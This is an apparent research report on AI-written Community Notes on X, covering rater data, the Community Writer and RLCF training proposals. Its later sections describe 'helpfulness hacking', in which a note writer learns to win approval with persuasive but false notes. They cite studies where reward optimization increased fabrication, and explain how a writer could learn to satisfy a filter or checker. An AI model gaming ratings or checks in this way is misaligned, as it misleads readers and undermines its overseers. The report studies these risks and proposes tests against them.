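AI-written notes have an advantage over human notes of about 10 percentage points among raters at the center and at −0.5. The advantage falls to 1 point at +0.5, and beyond about +0.55 raters prefer the human notes. A version of the model that sorts raters into three groups also gives a gain of only about 1 point on the right, much less than the 6 points in the raw averages.

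If raters were split into two equal camps at −0.5 and +0.5, and the model had no penalties, a gain of 10 points in the first camp and 1 point in the second would raise the note's intercept by about 0.06. It would also push the note's factor toward the left.

The AI writer's choice of sources may explain the weaker response from right-leaning raters. It cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes, compared with 1.6 percent of notes written by people, who were more than four times as likely to link to posts on X. Right-leaning raters may trust large news organizations less, or they may be warier of the label that marks a note as AI-written, but Li and Bakker's data don't show which.

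The advantage is also smaller when the same person rates both notes. In 71 percent of nearly 22,000 such comparisons, the rater gave both notes the same rating. When the ratings differed, the AI note did better 54 percent of the time. X's own scores show no clear winner. The AI note scored higher in 52 percent of pairs, or in 46 percent if every post counts equally. These results suggest that raters slightly preferred this AI writer's notes to the human notes beside them, but that this made little difference to what X displayed.

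Average human notes are also an easy standard to beat. Li and Bakker's AI writer had a higher display rate than 85 percent of individual human writers, but many of them had written very little. The best volunteers do far better. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) lists the contributors with the most helpful notes since September 1 of that year. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle led the list because it wrote so many notes, 1,143 in all, of which 174 (15 percent) were rated helpful. Two human contributors succeeded with 53 of 102 notes (52 percent) and 53 of 69 (77 percent).

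### Good sources, unnecessary corrections

The reasons raters selected suggest why they liked the AI notes. When Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same posts, favorable raters credited AI notes with good sources 58 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for human notes. Critical raters called AI notes argumentative or biased 15 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for human notes.

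The AI notes were about nine words longer on average than the human notes and were written at a tenth-grade reading level, while human notes were closer to seventh grade. When Li and Bakker added length, number of links, reading level, tone and toxicity to their model, the AI advantage at the center fell only from 10.4 to 8.8 points, so these features explain little of it. The researchers didn't measure how confident or persuasive the notes sounded. Earlier evidence raised the worry that raters reward polish, and polish of that kind could still matter here.

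The AI writer's main weakness was correcting things that didn't need correcting. Critical raters ticked "not needed" in 37 percent of their ratings of AI notes and 26 percent of their ratings of human notes. Purnell found the same pattern across all AI writers, whose notes were marked "not needed" in 50.6 percent of "not helpful" ratings, compared with 42.4 percent for human notes. One AI note correctly identified the origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke. Another pointed out that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had said there.

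AI-written notes that raters consider unnecessary are often true, so writing them is a less serious fault than inventing facts, but rating them takes up volunteers' time. Purnell counted 277,282 ratings in which volunteers called an AI note unnecessary, and estimated that these took about 6,900 hours, assuming a minute and a half for each.

Yet AI notes that mentioned satire or jokes did unusually well. X displayed 25.9 percent of them, compared with 6.6 percent of human notes of this kind. Purnell sorted notes by the words they contain, so this group probably includes many that warn that a realistic-looking post is satire. AI writers can apparently identify jokes that some readers will take seriously, but they are worse at not adding notes to jokes that everyone understands.

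The advantage of Li and Bakker's AI writer also varied by subject. It was largest on health, at 17 points among centrist raters, followed by conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. It was 7 points on wars and foreign affairs, and only 3 points on posts containing AI-generated images or video, which could be due to chance. The writer did best where authoritative sources are easy to find, and it had no specialized tool for detecting fake images.

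It showed similar limits in deciding when not to write a note. People went on to write notes on 94 percent of the sports posts it skipped for lack of evidence, and on 73 percent of the AI-generated content it skipped for the same reason. Across all posts it skipped for lack of evidence, 12 percent eventually had a human note on display.

### A success rate that leaves out most notes

Purnell's most favorable figure for AI is the "verdict success rate", the share of notes with a verdict that were rated helpful. The rate is 88.8 percent for AI notes (5,673 of 6,391) and 68.5 percent for human notes (35,118 of 51,248). It excludes notes that had no verdict, which made up 80 percent of the 31,464 notes submitted by AI writers and 87 percent of the about 392,000 submitted by other contributors.

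Purnell leaves out notes with too few ratings on the grounds that they haven't had a fair test. But the measure also leaves out notes that had plenty of ratings and failed to win agreement across the divide, so it is a poor guide to how well a writer bridges that divide.

Purnell uses the rate to forecast that X would display 6,193 of 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings if they got enough. This assumes that every note would reach a verdict. But X displayed only about 26 percent of the AI notes that did have enough ratings, because most of the rest stayed undecided. If the same share held, X would display about 1,800 of the 7,040 notes, and perhaps fewer, since notes with too few ratings tend to be on less visible posts.

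Purnell also calculated that AI notes used 304 ratings for each note displayed, while human notes used 908. The gap is threefold because X displayed AI notes at twice the rate of human notes, and because AI notes received fewer ratings on average (55, versus 81 for human notes). The lower average doesn't necessarily reflect efficiency, since a note that arrives late gets fewer ratings whatever its quality, and a displayed note keeps receiving ratings beyond those needed to display it.

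Li and Bakker's data give a fairer comparison because they cover AI and human notes on the same posts. The AI writer's notes took about 455 ratings for each one displayed, and human notes took about 610. The AI still did better, but human notes needed only about a third more ratings rather than three times as many.

### The Community Writer at full scale

Most of the results so far come from a period when AI wrote a small share of notes. In June 2026, by contrast, X's own Community Writer wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of displayed ones, while using 22 percent of all ratings, according to Miller and colleagues.

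Community Writer therefore needed about a quarter as many ratings per displayed note as everyone else. X displayed Community Writer's notes about 1.6 times as often as others', but the larger factor was that each note received fewer ratings, partly because of early deletion. A stricter comparison is with X's "top writers", the few contributors with strong records. Of the ratings on Community Writer notes, 29 percent went to notes that X displayed, compared with 17 percent for top writers.

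X displayed only about 9 percent of the roughly 40,000 notes that the Community Writer submitted in four weeks, half the rate that Purnell found for AI writers in the preceding months. The Community Writer takes on posts that show weaker signs of needing a note, and its deleted notes count as failures. A high display rate from a small, selective AI writer is therefore a poor guide to how the same approach would perform at scale.

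The timing disadvantage has also shrunk. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note that stayed up, the Community Writer was first 60 percent of the time because it had access to X's largest feed. Its notes received 55 percent of all views of displayed notes, slightly more than their share of those notes.

### More coverage from fewer writers

AI writers have increased the number of corrections the public sees. Miller and colleagues report that displayed notes per day rose 86 percent from the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer joined, to September 20, 2026. In June, 42 percent of posts with a displayed note had no human proposal, and 30 percent had no AI proposal.

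Miller and colleagues interpret the 42 percent as posts where people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. Some people surely did, but others may never have seen the post, and some might have written a good note themselves if the AI hadn't written one first. We therefore can't infer from this division of work how many posts would have gone without a note if the AI hadn't written one.

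Changes in human output are a better test. Purnell found that people wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month through March 2026, with no sign of decline as AI output grew. The shares Miller and colleagues report imply that everyone except the Community Writer proposed about 58,000 notes in four weeks of June, equivalent to about 62,000 in a 30-day month. Other AI writers wrote some of those, so human output was probably near the bottom of its earlier range.

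However, fewer human notes seem to reach the public. For every 100 notes that X displayed before AI writers joined, it displayed 186 a year later. In DiResta's count for September 2026, the Community Writer wrote 55 percent of notes with helpful status, which would be about 102 of the 186. That leaves 84 for everyone else, so displayed human notes fell by at least 16 percent. This is a rough estimate because the two sources cover slightly different dates. AI notes may be taking ratings that human notes would have received, or people may have written about harder subjects that year. The AI writers still added several times as many displayed notes as people lost.

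A platform could measure how much AI notes displace human ones by withholding AI notes from a random 2 percent of eligible posts for a month. If people wrote more notes on those posts than on similar posts where AI notes were still allowed, the difference would show how much human work the AI was replacing.

The extra coverage comes from very few accounts. In November 2025, eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes that became visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of the notes that became visible in the first three weeks of May 2026.

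Known operators outside X include the developer nathanpmyoung, the academics Li and Bakker, and the journalist Mahadevan. But X's own accounts probably already contributed much of the total in May, given the Community Writer's share in June.

Human ratings limit the damage that a dominant writer can do with any single note, but they don't correct a slant in what it covers. A mistake in its model or instructions could also recur in thousands of drafts. Purnell adds that users would see far fewer corrections if a productive AI writer stopped working. The gain in coverage is large enough to be worth having, but it makes the public record depend on one company's software to a degree that ratings alone can't fix.

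### A rejected draft that spread anyway

Zesty Walnut Grackle, the AI writer that led Mantzarlis's list, wrote the false note about MSNBC's footage of a crowd in Boston. The note, which spread as a screenshot, dated the video to a 2017 protest, but the video showed the "No Kings" rally against President Trump on Boston Common on October 18, 2025.

PolitiFact used a television monitoring service to confirm that MSNBC had aired the footage on the day of the rally, and found that four Boston stations had broadcast similar views. The draft looked well sourced because it cited three links, but none of them supported the claim that the footage was old, as BBC Verify's Thomas Copeland wrote in a passage quoted by The Alaska Current (2025).

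Only contributors could see the draft on X, but one account posted a screenshot of it and accused MSNBC of "the biggest FRAUD in American history". The image, which the fact-checking site Lead Stories reproduced, still included the words "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". Senator Ted Cruz, in a since-deleted post, accused Democrats of passing off a 2017 video as new.

Copeland reported that Grok then falsely told users the footage was from 2017, and BBC Verify concluded that the chatbot had apparently taken this claim from the unapproved note. People then shared screenshots of Grok's answer and the note together, as if they were two independent sources. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the AI writer eventually corrected itself and posted a screenshot of its mistaken note.

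Bridging worked here only in that the false note never won approval. Before anyone had judged the draft, people who wanted to believe its claim ignored the status label, and a chatbot apparently used the draft as evidence. A system for checking AI claims should therefore prevent other AI systems from searching undecided drafts. It could also show each draft to a small group of raters first, so that fewer people could copy it.

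A screenshot filter like the Community Writer's might have stopped this particular note, but X doesn't require other AI writers to use one.

### Whether the notes are accurate

Li and Bakker, Purnell, De and colleagues, and Miller and colleagues all measured what raters thought of the AI-written notes on X. None of these studies had experts check whether the notes were true.

Miller and colleagues cite two studies that tested AI-written corrections away from the live platform. Zhou and colleagues used expert evaluation, and the *GitSearch* study used two human evaluators. These studies can show that an AI can write accurate corrections, but not that X's AI writers do so across tens of thousands of posts a month, or that raters catch the errors.

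The available data give only indirect evidence of how accurate AI notes are. In Li and Bakker's study, critical raters ticked "incorrect" about as often for AI notes (24.0 percent) as for human ones (22.6 percent). AI notes had fewer critical ratings, so they probably drew fewer complaints about accuracy in total, but raters can only report errors they notice. The AI writer's sources were somewhat more reliable according to Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. However, those grades covered only 58 percent of the links in AI notes and 38 percent of those in human notes, and a note can misrepresent a reliable source.

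Raters have caught some obvious mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI draft saying that an incident in September 2025 took place after Trump's presidency had ended, and another that called the sitting president a "private citizen." Neither won approval. Nearly any rater could spot those errors without looking anything up, so these cases are little evidence of how raters handle a wrong dosage or a misread court ruling.

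The posts that Li and Bakker studied would be a good place to measure accuracy. The 814 posts with both kinds of note have 821 AI notes and 1,331 human ones, almost enough for a blind expert audit to distinguish a 2 percent error rate from a 4 percent one. The audit would show whether AI notes contain more errors than human ones, and comparing its verdicts with the existing ratings would show whether raters are better at noticing errors in one kind than in the other. X displayed only a few hundred of these notes, so an audit of errors in displayed notes would need a larger sample.

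## Training and revising AI with the ratings

Ratings determine which AI-written notes X displays, but a developer can also use them to train the AI that writes the notes. Li and colleagues proposed a method for this, reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), in a research agenda, but didn't test it. X has since trained Grok models on Community Notes data. A separate feature lets volunteers correct Grok's drafts.

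### From past ratings to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, software gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. RLCF gets its reward from a simulated jury. A second model learns from past ratings how different types of rater judge notes, then predicts how each type would rate every new draft. Software combines these predictions into an expected note intercept, the score the draft would probably get from real raters of those types, and uses it as the reward.

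Suppose the writer produces two drafts about a post on vaccine deaths. The first mocks the post's author, and the jury model predicts that it will please 90 percent of one camp and 20 percent of the other. The second explains what the figures include, and the model predicts 75 and 65 percent. With two equally weighted camps, μ at 0.17 and no penalties, the expected intercepts are 0.38 and 0.53, so training pushes the writer toward the second style.

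The jury model could instead predict the final score in one step. Predicting each camp's ratings separately takes more work, but it lets a developer see which camp is likely to object and compare the predicted ratings with the real ones.

For most language models, annotators instead compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a reward model learns a single score for each answer from everyone's choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. If 80% of the annotators belong to the first camp and prefer the mocking draft, while the rest prefer the other draft, the usual formula gives the mocking draft a reward ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher. Training on these pooled choices would then favor the draft that RLCF marks down.

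A pooled reward doesn't always rank the majority's favorite first, though. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data, it ranks answers by how often each one beats a randomly chosen alternative, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank three drafts in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Draft A wins 60 percent of its comparisons. Draft B wins 40 percent of its comparisons against A and all of them against C, averaging 70 percent, so B comes first even though most annotators prefer A.

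That tilt toward compromise is fragile. If the annotators split 80 to 20, A wins 80 percent of its comparisons and B only 60 percent. Many developers also keep only the majority's choice from each comparison before training, which would put A first even with the 60–40 split. Adding three close paraphrases of B to the 60–40 comparison would also put A first, because most of B's comparisons would then be with its own paraphrases, and its average would fall to 58 percent, below A's 60. RLCF avoids both problems in principle, because it weighs the camps separately and scores each draft on its own.

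### Supernotes, a test of the simulated jury

Four of the researchers who proposed RLCF had already tested a simulated jury in a system called Supernotes. A language model read the notes people had proposed on a post and wrote many candidate notes combining them. A scoring model trained on millions of past Community Notes ratings then picked the candidate that a varied group of raters was most likely to find helpful.

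The researchers recruited people to compare the Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. Participants rated the Supernotes significantly more helpful and preferred them 75.2 percent of the time when they had to choose.

This is good evidence that a simulated jury can help pick notes people like, but it is only a partial test of RLCF. The jury chose among finished drafts and didn't train the writer, so the writer couldn't learn the jury's weaknesses. Supernotes could also draw on the facts in several human notes, and the comparison doesn't separate that advantage from the jury's contribution. As Wu and colleagues observe, the method needs several human-written notes on the same post, so it can't be used on posts that volunteers have overlooked. Participants judged helpfulness, so their preference doesn't show whether the Supernotes were more accurate.

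### The Grok models X trained

X customized two of the Community Writer's Grok models with Community Notes data. CN Grok writes notes and, according to Miller and colleagues, needs only a short prompt because it was already trained for the task. The Helpfulness Rejector filters drafts by predicting whether raters will approve them. It can search the web, and the Community Writer runs it five times on each draft.

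As described, the rejector predicts the final verdict, not the ratings that different kinds of people would give. It is therefore closer to the one-step design that Li and colleagues decided against than to a simulated jury.

X has published a lot about the system around these models, including the full prompts for its writing models and filters. It has also released training code for the smaller models, which choose posts, evaluate drafts and delete failing notes. Miller and colleagues say only that CN Grok's own training uses "inputs about what people previously found helpful." They don't give the training method, the reward or the amount of data, and they report no audit of the model's accuracy. Outsiders can't easily learn more by building their own version, because X bans the use of its content to train foundation models.

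Grok's developer, xAI, also disclosed little about its training in general. The *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 assessment by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the company a zero on whether it discloses which data from its own products it uses to build models.

An especially important missing detail for oversight is whether X used the Helpfulness Rejector's predictions as CN Grok's reward. If it did, the filter is checking a model trained to score well on it, and will tend to miss any mistakes it rewarded. If X trained the two separately, the filter is a more independent check.

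X already has data that could show how much the customization helps. On a random tenth of posts, the Community Writer may submit notes from both CN Grok and the general-purpose Grok 4.20. Comparing the ratings within each pair and having experts check both notes would show what the extra training changed. Miller and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They found that, among notes with enough ratings to judge, the Community Writer had a higher display rate than other AI writers (p = 0.037), but it also has more filters and covers different posts, which could also explain the difference.

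The Community Writer's automatic rewriting has produced few helpful notes so far. In four weeks of June 2026, it redrafted notes on 35,993 posts where an earlier attempt hadn't yet succeeded. After filtering, it submitted new versions on 1,363 of them, and 78 gained helpful status. These redrafts repeat the ordinary writing process, so asking raters what was wrong with the first version might work better.

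### Volunteers correcting Grok's drafts

X began doing that on February 5, 2026, when it launched Collaborative Notes. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, Grok writes the draft and the system decides whether each new version is "a meaningful improvement."

De and colleagues describe a cycle in which a contributor with a strong writing record requests a note and Grok drafts one from the post, the replies, any images or video, and existing notes. Raters judge the draft as usual but can also write suggestions. The system then assesses whether the story has changed, which suggestions to adopt, and whether the result would differ enough to be worth publishing. It readily replaces a draft that has not-helpful status, but changes one that has helpful status only for a strong reason. Each new version counts as a new note.

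By May 5, 2026, the feature had produced 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, and volunteers had given 211,850 pieces of feedback. About 5 percent of the feedback was written suggestions, and the rest was ratings.

De and colleagues used an AI model to sort the suggestions by type, and its labels agreed well with those of two human researchers. They then looked at 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion and both versions had a score.

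| What the suggestion did | Share of suggestions | Associated change in note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a claim in the note | 40.1% | +0.085 |
| Called the note unnecessary or raised program rules | 21.4% | +0.086 |
| Asked for more context | 15.7% | No clear change |
| Criticized a source | 7.3% | No clear change |
| Proposed changes to wording or layout | 4.1% | +0.081 |

Most of the remaining suggestions expressed a personal opinion or objected to the use of AI. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing that anyone could check.

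Grok adopted 37.7 percent of criticisms of sources and 31.3 percent of suggestions about wording and layout, but only 1.2 percent of personal opinions and 4 percent of objections to AI. It adopted specific suggestions much more often than vague ones. Grok also decided whether a new version reflected a suggestion, so these rates depend partly on its assessment of its own revisions.

Changes to wording and layout were associated with almost as large a gain in ratings as corrections to a claim, while better sourcing had no clear effect. Sourcing may have helped by an amount too small to detect in 285 revisions, many of which combined several changes. Even so, an AI rewarded for such gains would learn to polish its prose at least as much as to correct its facts, which is a concern for anyone who wants to train on the ratings.

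The final versions scored significantly higher than the first drafts, and notes that went through more revisions improved more. De and colleagues credit human feedback for this, but some of the improvement probably comes from how the system works. It keeps revising unpopular drafts and mostly leaves popular ones alone, so a series of versions tends to end on a good score even if each revision is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Scores based on few ratings also fluctuate, so an unusually low first score will usually be followed by a higher one. Withholding human suggestions from Grok in a random subset of revisions would show how much they contribute.

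### Why so few of these notes appear

X displayed only 1.8 percent of Collaborative Notes, far below its rates for other AI-written notes and for human-written ones. If that figure counts each version of a note separately, the share of posts that ended up with a displayed note could be about 3 percent, which is still very low.

The main obstacle is a lack of ratings. The median Collaborative Note had 5 raters across all its versions, about half the number a note needs to appear. The median human note had 23, and the median AI note had 12. Each revision makes the shortage worse because the new version starts with no ratings. Only 40.9 percent of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, and 21.7 percent of them were still taking part by the fifth.

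The volunteers who take part aren't typical raters. They had made an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for raters of other notes, and were more sharply divided politically. Suggestions from people far from the center were associated with smaller gains in score.

The posts themselves may be harder to correct or less visible. More than three-quarters of them had no other proposed note, and a note with a small chance of appearing may still be better than none, so the low display rate is less damning.

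De and colleagues propose carrying ratings forward from one version to the next. For example, if 12 people rate both versions and their average rating rises by 0.15, the system could assume that the other raters of the first version would have raised their ratings by a similar amount. The new version would then need far fewer ratings. But people whose suggestions Grok adopted may be especially keen to return and approve the result, so the system should give more weight to raters who made no suggestions.

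The proposal to choose suggestions by how well similar ones have worked is riskier because, on the evidence so far, it would favor edits to wording over criticism of sources.

### Approval without accuracy

Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI writer learns to win high ratings with notes that are persuasive but wrong.

The closest experimental evidence comes from research on persuasion, which also rewards models for their effect on people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), using a reward model raised chatbots' persuasiveness by 2.32 percentage points but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, raised accuracy by 4.89 points but hardly affected persuasiveness.

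*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that training models by reinforcement learning on persuasive success alone substantially increased misaligned behavior, including fabrication. The training rewarded models for shifting people's beliefs, whether they did so honestly or not. Some of the fabrication was deceptive, and some was ordinary hallucination, in which a model produces false statements without any apparent aim to mislead.

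Bridging should be a better reward than persuasion, because a lie that pleases one camp will usually annoy the other. But it doesn't protect against errors that both camps miss. Raters also tend to skip claims that are hard to check, so an AI trained on their ratings could learn that it is seldom penalized for obscure false details.

One remedy is to withhold the reward from any draft whose sources don't support it:

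reward = s × expected note intercept

Here s is 1 if the draft passes a source check and 0 if it fails. A fluent draft with an expected intercept of 0.50 and a misused source would get 0, while a plainer draft with an expected intercept of 0.42 that passed would get 0.42. Wu and colleagues proposed staged checks that follow the same order, but used them to grade finished notes, not to train a writer. Of the health notes that raters had approved, 73.2 percent passed both source checks and a final prediction of helpfulness.

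The persuasion experiments suggest that such a remedy needn't make notes less popular. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* reports that combining a reward for aligned behavior with explicit guidance on strategy and a better starting model improved both alignment and persuasiveness, even in smaller models. This has not been tested on notes. Once a source checker affects the reward, the writer can also learn to satisfy the checker without being accurate. The developer should therefore keep some expert judgments out of training and use them only to audit the results.

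Li and colleagues also suggest adjusting the scoring algorithm so that polished AI writing doesn't count for too much. A fixed deduction for AI-written notes would be easy to apply, but it would penalize accurate notes as well as inaccurate ones.

### Notes that offend nobody

A writer trained only on expected approval may settle on a single safe style, which Li and colleagues call "optimally inoffensive." The problem also arises outside bridging. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that the Borda count can favor a bland answer everyone finds acceptable over a distinctive one that some people love and others hate. RLCF could strengthen the effect by giving the smaller camp's objections more weight.

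Vagueness is a greater danger than uniform style, which would matter little if the notes remained informative. Hardly anyone has a reason to object to "Experts dispute this figure", but it helps readers much less than explaining that the figure counts deaths from every cause.

Li and colleagues propose rewarding drafts that are new in style, framing or research, as well as those with high expected scores. In X's Collaborative Notes, one of the checks on Grok's drafts does nearly the opposite, rejecting those that are "stylistically unusual." That may keep out nonsense, but it also prevents raters from seeing whether an unfamiliar kind of note would work. However, drafts could earn a novelty reward through odd wording, which is easier to produce than a new line of research. It would make sense to give the bonus only to drafts that find relevant evidence other drafts missed.

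A related method has worked on political answers from chatbots. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), an AI judge scored each answer from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning), with the highest reward for a balanced 3. Because that reward alone would encourage evasive answers, the judge also scored helpfulness from 0 to 2, and an unhelpful answer received no reward however balanced it was. The trained model was more evenly helpful to both political sides than any leading model tested.

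A note writer's reward could include a similar condition. A developer could test whether it worked by showing readers a post with its note and asking them exactly what the post got wrong. If approval rises from one version of the writer to the next while fewer readers can answer, the notes are getting vaguer.

### When the simulated jury stops matching the real one

A jury model must predict how people will react to drafts nobody has rated, on posts about new events. Because it learned from past notes, most of them written by people, its predictions can become outdated as the raters, the news or the style of notes changes.

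Training also favors drafts that the jury model overrates. Suppose the true expected intercepts of a writer's drafts vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the jury model's errors vary by the same amount. If the writer picks the draft with the highest prediction out of 10, that draft will on average appear 0.22 better than a typical one but be only 0.11 better. If it picks from 100, the apparent gain is 0.35 and the real one 0.18. The drafts with the highest predictions are partly better and partly overrated, and picking from more drafts widens the gap between the apparent and real gains.

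Reinforcement learning can amplify such errors further. In the standard method that Halpern and colleagues analyze, a setting called β controls how strongly training optimizes for the reward. If the model was equally likely to write either of two drafts before training, and the jury wrongly scores one 0.05 higher, the trained model will write that draft e^(0.05β) times as often as the other. That is about 1.6 times as often when β is 10, and almost 150 times when β is 100.

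A developer can detect this by comparing the predicted ratings with those people still give the finished notes on X. The comparison should cover each camp separately, since predictions that are too high for one camp and too low for the other could cancel out. A small β and regular retraining on new ratings would limit the damage. The Community Writer's filter for repeated mistakes can respond to a change in raters' tastes much faster than a trained model can, because its 100 latest successes would cover roughly one day at June's rate of output.

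New ratings don't correct every error. If the jury wrongly expects a draft to fail, the writer never submits it, and nobody finds out that people would have liked it. Submitting a random 1 percent of discarded drafts would provide the missing evidence. For the Community Writer's largest feed in June, this would have added about 24 notes a day to the roughly 1,400 it was already submitting.

### A test for approval that outruns accuracy

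To catch helpfulness hacking, a developer needs to track predicted approval, real approval and accuracy across successive versions of the writer. Each version should write notes on the same set of posts, all newer than its training data. Human raters would judge the notes, and experts would check their accuracy without knowing which version wrote them.

| Predicted approval | Real approval | Accuracy | Likely explanation |
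|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The notes are improving |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falling | The writer is learning to please raters |
| Rises | Flat | Flat | The jury model no longer matches real raters |

The test should include drafts that the writer's filters would normally discard. Otherwise, a good filter could hide a decline in the writer's accuracy until the writer learned to get past the filter. The developer would need about 435 notes from each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5 to 10 percent.

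Flat accuracy can be harmless. If 98 percent of notes were already accurate, there would be little room for improvement, and approval might be rising because the notes had become clearer. To settle the matter with a harder test, the developer would give the old and new versions the same conclusions, some false and some true, and ask each version to write the most convincing notes it can. The developer would then show the notes, unpublished, to raters who have agreed to take part in an experiment.

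Suppose raters approve 40 percent of the old version's true notes and 10 percent of its false ones, but 45 percent of the new version's true notes and 20 percent of its false ones. Approval has risen for both kinds, but a true note is now only a little more than twice as likely as a false one to be approved, down from four times as likely. The developer should then stop training on that reward, because each further gain in approval would make the raters' approval weaker evidence that a note is true.

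## Using bridging to check what AI systems say

Researchers have mostly measured how bridging works for short notes on public posts. Using it to check an AI system's own answers is still largely a proposal. X comes closest, because contributors can write a note on any post and Grok often answers users in public posts. A wrong answer can therefore get a note if a contributor happens to see it, though this doesn't work for answers in private chats. *Collective Constitutional AI* used a bridging score at an earlier step, to choose principles for a model, and not to check the model's answers.

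The broadest proposal is "community notes for everything", from *Design Sketches* (2025) by Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI. A browser layer would put a short card of context beside questionable claims anywhere on the internet. AI would write the cards, and readers would see only those that a large consensus finds helpful. The layer could cover AI answers too, but the proposal leaves most practical choices open, and private chats make several of them harder.

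### Claims, answers and reports

Raters could judge a single claim, a whole answer or a long report. Rating a whole answer takes little work, because 40 people need to give only 40 ratings. But if an answer contains twelve claims, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all twelve are right is only 54 percent. A rater who finds one wrong date must either reject the whole answer, including eleven correct claims, or approve it with the error.

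Rating each claim separately solves that problem but takes twelve times as many ratings. It also removes context, so if an answer about a drug describes the benefits accurately but omits the main risk, every sentence in it would pass. It would make sense to have people rate the factual claims one at a time, then judge whether the whole answer left out anything important.

A report with 100 claims would need 4,000 ratings at 40 per claim. Raters could instead judge its main conclusion and a random sample of 20 claims. If ten of the 100 claims are wrong, the sample will include at least one wrong claim about 90 percent of the time.

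The form also needs an "I can't judge this" option. Volunteers on X can skip a note they don't understand, but a panel member who has to rate a claim may guess.

Software would have to split the answers into claims. Forethought suggests a tool that extracts every claim "a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model" and scores each against sources. The model that extracts the claims could accidentally reword a false sentence into a true one, so people should compare some of the extracted claims with the original text.

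### Sampling without exposing conversations

No panel can read everything a popular chatbot writes. X chooses candidate posts based on signs that users want a note, but according to Miller and colleagues, the posts in even its largest feed receive only 8.1 percent of views. User complaints would probably be a worse guide to a chatbot's errors, because people often ask it about things they don't know.

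Suppose users flag 1 percent of answers, and serious errors occur in 40 percent of the flagged answers and 3 percent of the rest. Then 3.4 percent of all answers contain serious errors, and users did not flag 88 percent of those. A designer therefore needs a random sample of answers to estimate the error rate, and should keep it separate from the flagged answers.

Privacy is another difficulty. A conversation may contain a diagnosis or a trade secret, so strangers can't simply read and rate it. The safest approach is to ask the model public questions and have the panel rate its answers. But these questions may differ from what people really ask, and a developer who learns them can prepare the model for them.

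To use real conversations, the designer could ask users for permission and have software restate each claim without personal details. The panel would see only claims that the model had made to, say, at least 100 unrelated people. This condition also reduces the number of ratings needed, since one verdict covers at least 100 answers. But it excludes advice tailored to one person, where a mistake may do the most harm. Doctors or lawyers bound by confidentiality could review that advice instead.

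### Who rates, and across which divide

X had about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, but ISD found that the numbers of ratings and active raters had stayed roughly flat for two years. ISD suggests that contributors have too little incentive to continue, partly because they rarely see their efforts make a difference. People rating claims from strangers' chats would see even less effect from their work, so a chatbot check would probably need a paid panel. Purnell assumes that each rating takes 1.5 minutes and values raters' time at $15 an hour, so 40 ratings would take an hour and cost $15.

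Panel members also need to stay long enough for their ratings to reveal their usual positions. A single thumbs-up or choice between two answers isn't enough, as Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey of social choice, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. If half of the annotators prefer answer A to answer B, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or two camps may hold strong and opposite views. Researchers can't tell these cases apart with one comparison per person, but they can with two under fairly mild conditions.

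Which divide to bridge depends on the country and the subject. The divide that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found usually, but not always, matched each country's main political divide, so a designer shouldn't assume that the American left-right divide applies everywhere.

AI answers may create another divide, between people who trust AI and people who don't. If that became the main divide in the ratings, people who distrust AI could block accurate answers only because an AI wrote them. Hiding who wrote each claim and mixing in claims written by people would reduce this risk. New panel members could also start by rating the same 50 claims on varied subjects, which would make their estimated positions easier to compare.

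### What a verdict changes

On X, verdicts on notes take hours. Purnell found that the median time to a first verdict was 6.0 hours for AI-written notes and 6.3 for human ones, and that a tenth took nearly two days. When ISD sampled popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, it found visible notes on only one in ten, and those notes took 46 hours on average to appear. A chatbot user will usually have read an answer, and perhaps acted on it, long before a panel could judge it.

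A verdict would therefore mostly affect later answers:

| Panel's verdict | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Both camps call the claim accurate | Record it in a public log |
| Both camps call it wrong | Correct future answers and notify people who received the claim |
| The camps disagree | Explain the dispute in future answers, and ask experts about high-stakes claims |
| Many members can't judge it | Send it to specialists |

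A log that includes accurate claims would let people distinguish claims that passed from claims nobody checked, which readers of Community Notes can't do. A "verified" badge would be riskier because users might treat agreement as proof.

Forethought proposes a faster method, in which a classifier predicts which cards readers will find helpful so that those cards can appear before people have rated them. Readers' reactions then serve as a check on the predictions. On X, by contrast, people decide whether a note is helpful before the public sees it. If the classifier selected 1,000 cards a day and were right about 90 percent of them, 100 cards that readers would reject would appear each day and stay up until enough people had rated them. That may be acceptable for cards about misdated photographs, but not for cards that accuse someone of a crime.

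### A budget for 1,000 corrections a day

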